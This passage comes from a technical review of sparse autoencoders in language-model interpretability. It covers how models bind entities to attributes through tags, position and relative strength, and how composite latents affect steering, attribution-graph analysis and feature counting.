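Wattenberg and Viégas also warn that, because of echo features, a direction that detects a property well could be poor for changing the model's behaviour. In their hypothetical example, a layer adds information about the previous word to each token. A probe for toxic text, trained only on the last token of each prompt, might learn the direction that represents the previous word's toxicity, since the last word is harmless. Subtracting that direction might do little if the model's next word depends more on the toxicity of the current word. They suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many latents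 onto their duplicates. Finding one would support the theory and help organise the dictionary.

Some relations may not be present in any single vector. In the language model BERT, the distance between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree can be read from the difference between their vectors. An SAE applied to one token at a time cannot use this difference, so Wattenberg and Viégas propose training dictionaries on differences between token vectors.

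### Tags that mark a pair

Separate tokens don't solve the problem when an entity and its attribute are far apart in a text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied passages that put Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair:

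- Alice + tag 0 for people, France + tag 0 for countries
- Bob + tag 1 for people, Thailand + tag 1 for countries

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

They tested this by editing the activations of LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. When they replaced the activations on "France" with those on the first country of another passage, the model paired Alice with the new country and still answered correctly about Bob. So the model looks up whichever country carries the first tag. They then changed the position information of the two names so that the names appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model doesn't simply pair a name with the nearest country.

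The third test swapped the tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between tag 1 and tag 0 by averaging over 500 samples. To swap the countries' tags, they added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second country's. They swapped the people's tags in the same way, using a difference estimated from the people's activations. The accuracies below measure how often the model gave the answer that the original passage supports.

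| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model answer with the other person's city almost every time, and swapping both sets restored the right answers. This is strong evidence that the model relies on whether the tags match.

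The tags also work outside the task that produced them. In passages with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from the same task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from questions about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from short biographies. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. They found the tags in every large enough model of the two families they studied, Pythia and LLaMA, but also found one question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism.

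This kind of binding needs no unit for "Alice in France". With 100 names and 100 countries there are 10,000 possible pairs, but the model needs only 200 directions and a few tags. The activations contain only sums of these directions and tags, and an attention layer forms the conjunction by comparing tags.

Wattenberg and Viégas worried that dictionaries could miss tags, because a tag only has to differ from the other tags in the same passage and could otherwise be random. The swaps are evidence against this for short lists, since they work only because the first tag is much the same in every passage. A dictionary could therefore learn a latent for that tag, though the latent would be hard to label because it stands for "first pair" and not for anything in the world. Alternatively, an SAE under a sparsity penalty could merge the tag with common countries and produce latents such as "France,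 in the first pair".

### Longer lists and more relations

Position in the list becomes a poor guide when the list is long. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their examples, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. In a second text, Ann comes second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about her. They copied the activation on the last token of the second text into the run on the first. The answer then shows what the copied activation contained:

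- "Jam" means that it contained the second position in the list.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself.

With 20 pairs, position determined Gemma-2-2B's answers at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of them in the middle. The name and the pointer contributed more there, and many of the remaining answers were near the right position.

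The answer "pie" could also mean that the activation already contained the word itself. To check, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the first. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the usual layer, but did when they copied it one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word. The earlier activation therefore held a pointer to a word in the text.

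A model that mixes all three sources predicted Gemma's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that uses only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than one that treats every answer as equally likely (0.5).

For the model to find "ale" by looking for "Ann", the activation on "ale" must contain some information about Ann. This copied information could produce an echo feature, and an SAE might also merge it with "ale" in a single latent.

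Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, added a second relation for each entity. In one passage, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, so the model has to track which person and which relation each city belongs to. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both almost perfectly. Plotted along the two main directions, the cities form a grid, with the order of the people along one axis and the order of the relations along the other.

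When Dai and colleagues moved the activation on "Berlin" across this grid, the model favoured "Berlin" as the answer to a question only while the activation was in the matching cell. The score for "Berlin" fell smoothly as the activation moved away from the centre. Disturbing the activations along the grid directions reduced accuracy considerably, while doing so along random directions had little or no effect.

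Each cell is a combination, such as "second person, second relation", but its position is the sum of two coordinates. Under the additivity criterion, the model stores the pair as a sum and reads it as a unit. A dictionary with one latent per cell would look composite compared with one that has a latent per axis, and either could describe the grid. The per-axis dictionary would need latents whose activation values matter, because the first and third people differ in how far along the axis they are.

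Other work studies the attention layers that compare the tags. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the part of queries and keys that encodes entity order from the part that encodes the word itself. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) treats tags as directions in the queries and keys of particular attention heads in Gemma-9B, and measures how much attention shifts to another pair when those directions change.

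### A known binding that an SAE only partly recovers

A toy model lets researchers compare a dictionary with a binding mechanism they fully understand. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* trained a two-layer transformer on lists of facts, each with an entity, a relation and an answer. *Investigating Relational Composition*, which appears to describe the same project, gives more detail. Each list has five to eight facts, and the model learned to return the answer for a given entity and relation with perfect accuracy.

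One attention head in the first layer writes an address for each fact, and another writes the answer. The second layer compares the question with the addresses and copies the answer from the best match. The address for each of the 1,000 pairs of entity and relation is almost exactly a sum:

address = average + entity part + relation part

This formula explained 99.8% of the variation between pairs. To confirm that the model uses the address, the researchers put the correct fact's address on a wrong fact and corrupted the original. The model then chose the wrong fact's answer about as strongly as it had chosen the right one before.

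They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, with an average of eight active per token. For each entity, relation or pair, they found the latent that detected it best and calculated its F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector. After the first layer, the average F1 was 0.958 for answers but only 0.195 for pairs of entity and relation, although a linear probe identified the pairs perfectly. The researchers take this as an example of information that a model uses but an SAE doesn't show cleanly.

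The SAE's F1 of 0.195 is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because a perfect factored code would score about the same. The figures imply 100 entities and 10 relations. In a perfect factored code, the best latent for a pair would be the entity's latent, which fires on all ten of that entity's pairs. It would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18. The output of the address head gives better evidence. A factored code would score 1 there for both entities and relations, but the SAE scored 0.585 and 0.778.

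The SAE's L0 may explain this. An address needs only two latents, one for the entity and one for the relation, but the SAE had to activate eight on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting L0 above the true number of active features also mixes features, although less than setting it too low. Training the same SAE with an L0 of two would show how much of the failure comes from binding and how much from the high L0.

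### Order carried by strength

The four-term sum at the start of this section is ambiguous only because every feature has the same strength. If the network gives one object's features twice the strength of the other's, the scenes differ:

2 red + 2 triangle + blue + square

2 blue + 2 triangle + red + square

The same four features are present in both, and their relative strengths show which belong together.

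*Order by Scale* found a mechanism of this type in a small attention-only transformer. The model has to record an ordered pair of tokens in one vector and then reproduce them in order. It stores a weighted sum of the two, and their relative weights encode the order. Matrix binding would instead give the first and second tokens separate sets of directions.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (ICML 2026) trained SAEs on a model of this kind to find where they represent token order. In one SAE, the activation of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second, while 98% of latents had absolute correlations below 0.004. Scaling the highly correlated latent made the model swap the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs, or 77.8% of the outputs where the latent was active. Since scaling an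 inactive latent changes nothing, these figures imply that it was active on about 64% of inputs.

The intervention shows that the model uses the information in this latent. It doesn't show that the latent carries all of the order information, since a correlation of 0.807 accounts for about 65% of the variation. The result also comes from a toy task with two tokens. Strength is harder to use as a marker when a vector holds many objects or when strength already represents something else, such as how vivid a colour is. *Order by Scale* doesn't test for the mechanism in large language models.

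If large models use it, several common methods will miss it. Clarke and colleagues counted how often latents fire together, and Bolik and colleagues compared sets of active latents. Both methods treat a latent as either on or off, so neither would distinguish the two sums above, which have the same four active latents.

### When splitting a latent would lose the pairing

Some latents that look like artefacts of a dictionary may be traces of binding. Whether a researcher can safely split them depends on how the network binds:

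| How the network binds | What a dictionary might contain | When the pairing gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | "Red triangle" on the token "triangle" | If researchers pool active latents over a whole passage |
| Tags | "France, in the first pair" | If the split keeps "France" but has no latent for the tag |
| Matrices | Two latents for "red", one of them for copies | If researchers merge latents with the same label |
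| Products | One latent per pair, with little overlap between pairs | If researchers replace the latent with its parts |
| Relative strengths | Ordinary latents whose values matter | If researchers record only which latents are on |

The combined latent itself is the right unit only when binding uses products, the case with the least evidence from current language models. When binding uses tags or separate tokens, splitting is harmless as long as the dictionary and the researcher keep the tag or the position.

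The risk is probably greatest in models that output one vector for a whole text instead of one per token, such as the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied. An embedding that distinguishes "a red triangle and a blue square" from "a blue triangle and a red square" can't be just a sum of four fixed-strength features, one for each color and shape. If Peng and colleagues' postulate holds for such an embedding, then either some of its atoms represent pairs or tags, or the strengths of its atoms encode the pairing. If the embedding doesn't distinguish the two texts, it contains no binding information for a dictionary to lose.

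A test for language models could start with pairs of passages that contain the same words but swap the colours. The researcher trains an SAE on the model and finds latents that fire on "red triangle" but not on "blue triangle" or "red square". A meta-SAE or a second dictionary then divides each latent's direction into a sum of parts and a remainder. In the GPT-2 dictionary of Leask and colleagues, the remainder was almost half of the variance, so there is plenty of room for something besides the parts. Next, the researcher removes the remainder wherever the latent fires in the passage, lets the model continue, and asks two questions:

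- Which shapes and colours does the passage mention?
- What colour is the triangle?

If the model still answers the first question correctly but guesses on the second, the remainder carries the binding, and replacing the latent with its parts would lose that binding. If both answers stay correct, the model doesn't need the remainder for binding, though it may use the remainder for something else. If both fail, the edit has damaged the model too much for us to conclude anything about binding.

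In this test, the edit has to cover every token of the passage, because otherwise the model could read the pairing from an unedited token. Removing a random component of the same length would show how much damage any edit of that size does. The researcher should also take the remainder from some colours and shapes and test it on others, since a vector that works for only one pair might just encode those words. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) takes this precaution with tags, estimating them from half of the entities and testing them on the other half.

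Binding may be only part of what a latent does, so a graded measure would help. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures how much of a model's behaviour is left unexplained by simply adding up the latents' effects. This residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often small. It was lower for simple copying and subject-verb agreement than for factual recall. If combined latents encode binding, the residual should be larger for questions about which colour goes with which shape than for questions about which colours are present.

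An easier first step, which Wattenberg and Viégas suggest, is to build artificial activations with a known binding mechanism and train dictionaries on them. Ten colours and ten shapes, with two objects in every vector, would be enough. With product binding, a dictionary needs a latent for each of the 100 colour-shape pairs to reconstruct the vectors sparsely, so one with 20 latents should do badly. If the vectors are plain sums of colour and shape vectors, 20 latents should reconstruct them perfectly, and any latents for pairs in a wider dictionary would be artefacts of training.

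## Consequences for steering, circuit analysis and counting features

Researchers use sparse dictionaries to change what a model does, to trace how it reaches an answer and to list the concepts it represents. Composite latents affect all three uses, and Olah's example of five colours and three shapes illustrates how. Suppose that a network reads colour and shape separately, all eight directions are at right angles, and every colour and shape has strength 1, but the dictionary has one latent for each of the fifteen combinations.

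### Steering with fifteen latents

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. With a dictionary, researchers usually do this by raising or lowering a latent. Raising the "red triangle" latent by 1.41 adds one unit of red and one of triangle, so a researcher who wants only more red also gets more triangle.

Removing red is harder. The researcher has to find the latents for red triangles, red circles and red squares. If all combinations are equally common, missing one of them leaves red untouched on a third of red objects. Switching off all three also removes the shapes, because no other latent represents them.

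Swapping latents avoids this problem. Replacing "red triangle" with "blue triangle" at the same activation subtracts red, adds blue and leaves triangle unchanged. Adding the same difference vector to a red circle turns it blue. A combined code therefore allows precise edits, but only if the researcher knows which latents differ in colour alone.

A researcher with labelled examples can compute colour vectors without a dictionary. The average activation over red objects minus the average over all objects is 0.8 red minus 0.2 of each other colour, because the shapes cancel out. Subtracting the "red" vector from a "blue" vector computed the same way gives exactly blue minus red.

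### Editing names in GPT-2 Small

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses vectors of this kind as a benchmark for SAEs. It studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name.

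Three attributes describe each sentence: the name to predict (the indirect object), the repeated name (the subject), and which of the two comes first. The researchers computed a supervised feature for every value of each attribute by averaging. To change the predicted name, they subtracted one name's feature and added another's. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a sentence that contained the new name. For the edits that tested this properly, the predictions matched more than 80% of the time.

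For each edit, an algorithm chose a few SAE latents to remove and a few to add, getting as close as possible to the target activation, whether or not those latents matched the three attributes. Edits using SAEs trained only on sentences of this type could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. These edits needed to change more latents than the supervised method did, and the successful ones replaced a larger part of the activation.

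SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse. They often required changes to 32 or more latents, and the edits sometimes removed nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed. These SAEs controlled the model about as well as task-trained SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values.

The conclusion changed when Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) revised the paper to include TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. In these SAEs, edits that removed one latent and added another controlled the model about as well as the supervised features did, and TopK SAEs did especially well. Ordinary L1 SAEs were still much worse.

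The new SAEs had favourable conditions, however. They were trained only on sentences from the task, and the TopK SAE had exactly three active latents, one for each attribute. Nobody knows the right number of active latents for general text, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work suggests that a wrong number makes SAEs mix features.

The revised paper also tests TopK SAEs trained on general text, using a small model that writes children's stories. The test sentences mention a child who loves an animal and a sport, and end with "really loved both". When the researchers changed the animal with supervised features, the model preferred the new animal 73% of the time and still preferred the right sport 83% of the time. Changing two to eight SAE latents didn't produce the full effect. The original conclusion therefore still holds for SAEs trained on general text, the kind researchers normally use,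 in the two small models tested.

### How much of the difficulty comes from composites

Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs mostly spread each name over several latents, each of which also fires on other names. Such latents are polysemantic rather than composite. So they measured poor control, but nobody has traced it to composite latents.

In the keys of the name movers, which determine how much attention a name receives, some SAE latents were composites that represented a particular name in a particular position. A comparison made for another purpose suggests that each is the sum of a name feature and an order feature. It used two sets of supervised features, one with separate features for names and order, and one with a feature for each combination of the two. The separate features accounted for 91% to 100% of the variance in what the combined features reconstructed, and for about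 100% in the keys. The activations therefore contain almost nothing about the combination beyond the name and the order, although a later layer could still respond to the combination non-additively.

Edits take more work with the combined features. To reverse the order of the names with separate features, a researcher removes one feature and adds one. With combined features, the researcher has to remove two and add two, and has to know both names to choose them.

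Makelov and colleagues also consider an extreme case, an SAE with one latent for every combination of indirect object, subject and order. It would need about 93,000 latents, compared with fewer than 500 if each feature had its own latent. Swapping one latent for another could make any edit, but only because each latent contains the whole activation. To detect this, they also measure the share of the reconstruction that an edit removes. In the coloured-shape example, removing "red" takes away half of a red triangle's reconstruction, while removing "red triangle" takes away all of it.

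### Names without latents

An SAE can also lack a latent for something the model uses. Makelov and colleagues found this in one name-mover head whose queries contain both the indirect object and the subject. Removing either name changed the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.5 logits (the scores from which the model computes word probabilities), compared with an average preference of 3.3.

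The researchers trained SAEs with 1,024 to 8,192 latents on these queries, using a wide range of penalties, and counted the names for which some latent had an F1 of at least 0.5. The best SAEs had such latents for 85% of the names as indirect objects, but for only about 10% of the names as subjects. The researchers call this feature occlusion.

The researchers suspected that the SAEs missed most subject names because the supervised features for subjects were slightly shorter vectors than those for indirect objects. When they subtracted part of the indirect-object features from the activations, the SAEs learned more subject names. A toy model with the same difference in length showed a similar effect, although it weakened when the researchers accepted less accurate latents. Someone who wants to edit the subject with these SAEs can't find a latent for most names, even though the head uses them.

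The same head showed the opposite problem with the order of the names. The order has only two possible values, but the SAEs spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small subset of sentences, and these subsets had no clear interpretation and hardly overlapped. SAEs trained with different random seeds or different data learned similar latents more often than chance would predict, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. A researcher would have to find all of these latents to change the order reliably.

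This over-splitting can lower the training loss. In a toy data set with two clusters of points, a dictionary with 1,000 randomly placed latents had a lower loss than the ideal two-latent dictionary at every penalty weight the researchers tried.

### Tracing a computation through combined latents

An attribution graph shows how a model reaches its answer to one prompt. Its nodes are mainly the active latents, and its edges are estimates of how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the output.

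On a single red triangle, the combined code gives a smaller graph than the factored code, with one active latent instead of two. But if "red triangle" has a strong edge to the output, the graph doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered. The researcher has to compare several prompts to find out, and the influence of red is then divided among three latents.

Suppose a later component responds only to red, with strength 1, and all fifteen combinations are equally common. A plain "red" latent would have an average influence of 0.2 per input, while each of the three combined latents that include red would average 0.067. If the researcher discards every edge below 0.1, the factored graph shows the effect of red but the combined graph doesn't.

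The number of possible connections grows too. If the network passes colour and shape unchanged from one layer to the next, two factored dictionaries have eight connections between them, one for each colour and each shape. In two combined dictionaries, each of the 15 latents connects to seven later latents: its own counterpart, two others with the same colour and four others with the same shape, for a total of 105 connections.

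These harms follow from the arithmetic, but nobody appears to have measured how much composite latents enlarge the graphs of real models. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B often has 600 to 5,000 latents. Researchers therefore group latents with related meanings into supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate by Lindsey and colleagues that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours.

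### Automatic grouping

Birardi and Paulo automate the grouping with fixed rules. They run several related prompts through the model and group latents that respond to the same words in the same way. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had 1,182 latents, and the method placed 458 of them in eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Austin". A public graph annotated by hand for the same prompt has 21 latents in five groups. The automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from the input to the output, compared with 30% for the hand-annotated groups.

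They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For each of the 49 other states, they suppressed the groups for its city, state or capital and amplified the corresponding groups for Dallas, Texas or Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 states with the automatic Dallas groups and for 38 with the human ones. It never did so with random latents, and it did so for at most six states with the most influential latents, chosen regardless of meaning.

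Each state counted as a success if any combination of groups worked, so these figures show what is possible with tuning. The random latents had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair. On all pairs of states, the method succeeded 73% of the time. It did about as well on book authors (78%), but worse on company founders (42%) and painters (19%).

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which the language model GPT-5 mini groups latents based on their descriptions. This costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 latents and $0.60 for one with about 585. On 15 graphs that people had also annotated, another model used each group's description to predict which texts activated its latents. It was right about 82% of the time for both human and automatic groups. For questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 graphs. Suppressing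 that group made the correct answer less likely.

Grouping latents solves part of the problem with a combined code. Putting "red triangle", "red circle" and "red square" in one group combines the influence of red, which was split across the three latents. But these methods assign each latent to at most one group, so the "red triangle" latent can't count towards both red and triangle. If a component responds only to shape and the researcher has grouped the latents by colour, the "red" group will seem to influence it on every red object.

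*ADAG* (2026) describes a method that groups latents by what influences them and what they influence, rather than by their descriptions. This keeps latents with opposite effects on the output out of the same group, where they would weaken steering with that group. The method could also separate "red triangle" from "red circle" if a component responds to triangles. But it puts each latent in a single group, so it can't divide a latent whose parts have different effects.

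Grouping can also hide combinations that the model uses. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure, which includes units for pairs of digits. A researcher therefore has to know which latents are composites before deciding whether to merge or keep them, and descriptions alone don't show this.

### How many features, and which ones

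Counting latents in the example gives fifteen features for colour and shape, when the network has eight. A dictionary with 16 latents would have room for only one other feature with the combined code, compared with eight with the factored code. A single dictionary can therefore overstate the number of features in one area and leave out features elsewhere, as in Till's example, where the dictionary uses a latent for a common pair instead of a rare feature.

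The total number of latents is not a count of features either, because researchers choose it in advance. Counting only the latents that fire doesn't help much. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on web text, using a different part of GPT-2 for each. Between 20% and 90% of the latents in each SAE fired less than once per million activations, so the number in use ranged from about 800 to 6,600. The parts of the network differ, but some of this variation probably comes from training.

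In the coloured-shape example, the latents' directions give a better count of the features. The fifteen directions span only seven dimensions, because each is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. That is one fewer than the eight colours and shapes, because every object has exactly one of each, so the total amounts of colour and shape are always equal. If the network had a separate direction for each combination, the latents would span fifteen dimensions. This check doesn't work for a whole language model, whose features probably outnumber its dimensions.

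A composite code can also make a concept seem to be missing. Suppose a researcher searches the fifteen latents for one that detects red. The best candidates, such as "red triangle", fire only on red objects but miss two-thirds of them, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The best latent for "triangle" catches only a fifth of triangles and has an F1 of 0.33. If the researcher requires an F1 of 0.8, the dictionary seems to contain no colours or shapes, although these are the only features the network uses.

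This particular error is inferred rather than measured, but Makelov and colleagues did measure the underlying problem. Their SAEs lacked accurate latents for about 90% of the subject names, even though the attention head demonstrably used those names. The cause was probably feature strength rather than composition. Either way, a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, so an audit that searches a dictionary for a worrying concept and finds nothing can't rule out that the model represents it.

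A supervised test is better for this purpose. Makelov and colleagues show that, with enough data, the supervised feature for an attribute shrinks to zero if no linear probe can detect the attribute. A researcher can therefore collect labelled examples and check whether the feature is clearly longer than chance would explain. This works only for concepts the researcher has thought of, so it can't show that a dictionary's list is complete. It also can't show whether the network uses a factored or a combined code, a limitation Olah warned about for probes.

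### When the aim is discovery

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that researchers could not have named in advance. They distinguish this from acting on known concepts, where SAEs have done badly in large tests. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that those using SAE latents did not outperform those using the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning steered a model towards a chosen concept better than raising an SAE latent did.

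Peng, Movva and colleagues explain these results by pointing out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and that language models are already trained to follow instructions. They don't attribute the results to composite latents. The results therefore show that SAEs have been weak at detection and steering, but not that composites are the reason.

Their main example of discovery is a study of which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on the headlines' embeddings, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example, that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. Researchers can check the hypothesis by relabelling the headlines without the SAE. This check can expose a latent that fires unreliably, whereas in steering or detection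 an unreliable latent does direct harm.

The paper doesn't discuss composite latents, but the defence also applies to them when the aim is prediction. A weighted sum of the fifteen combined latents can match any weighted sum of the eight parts, because the weight for "red triangle" can be the sum of the weights for red and triangle. The combined latents can also represent effects that occur only for a particular combination. Narrow latents can be an advantage. Peng, Movva and colleagues note that a latent for "rabbit" can show that a model has planned to end a line of verse with that word, which would be unclear from a latent for all animals.

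The defence is weaker for discovery because each combination has fewer examples than its parts. Suppose a researcher has 1,500 headlines, 100 for each combination of colour and shape, and red increases clicks whatever the shape. If the 300 red headlines differ from the rest by three standard errors, the 100 headlines with red triangles differ from the rest by only about 1.6. Most researchers would not count that as a finding, so the researcher could miss the effect of red.

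With more data, the researcher would find that headlines with red triangles get more clicks than others. Labelling the headlines again would confirm this, because it is true, but wouldn't reveal that the hypothesis is too narrow. To find out that the shape is irrelevant, the researcher would have to compare red circles with blue circles, and red triangles with red circles.
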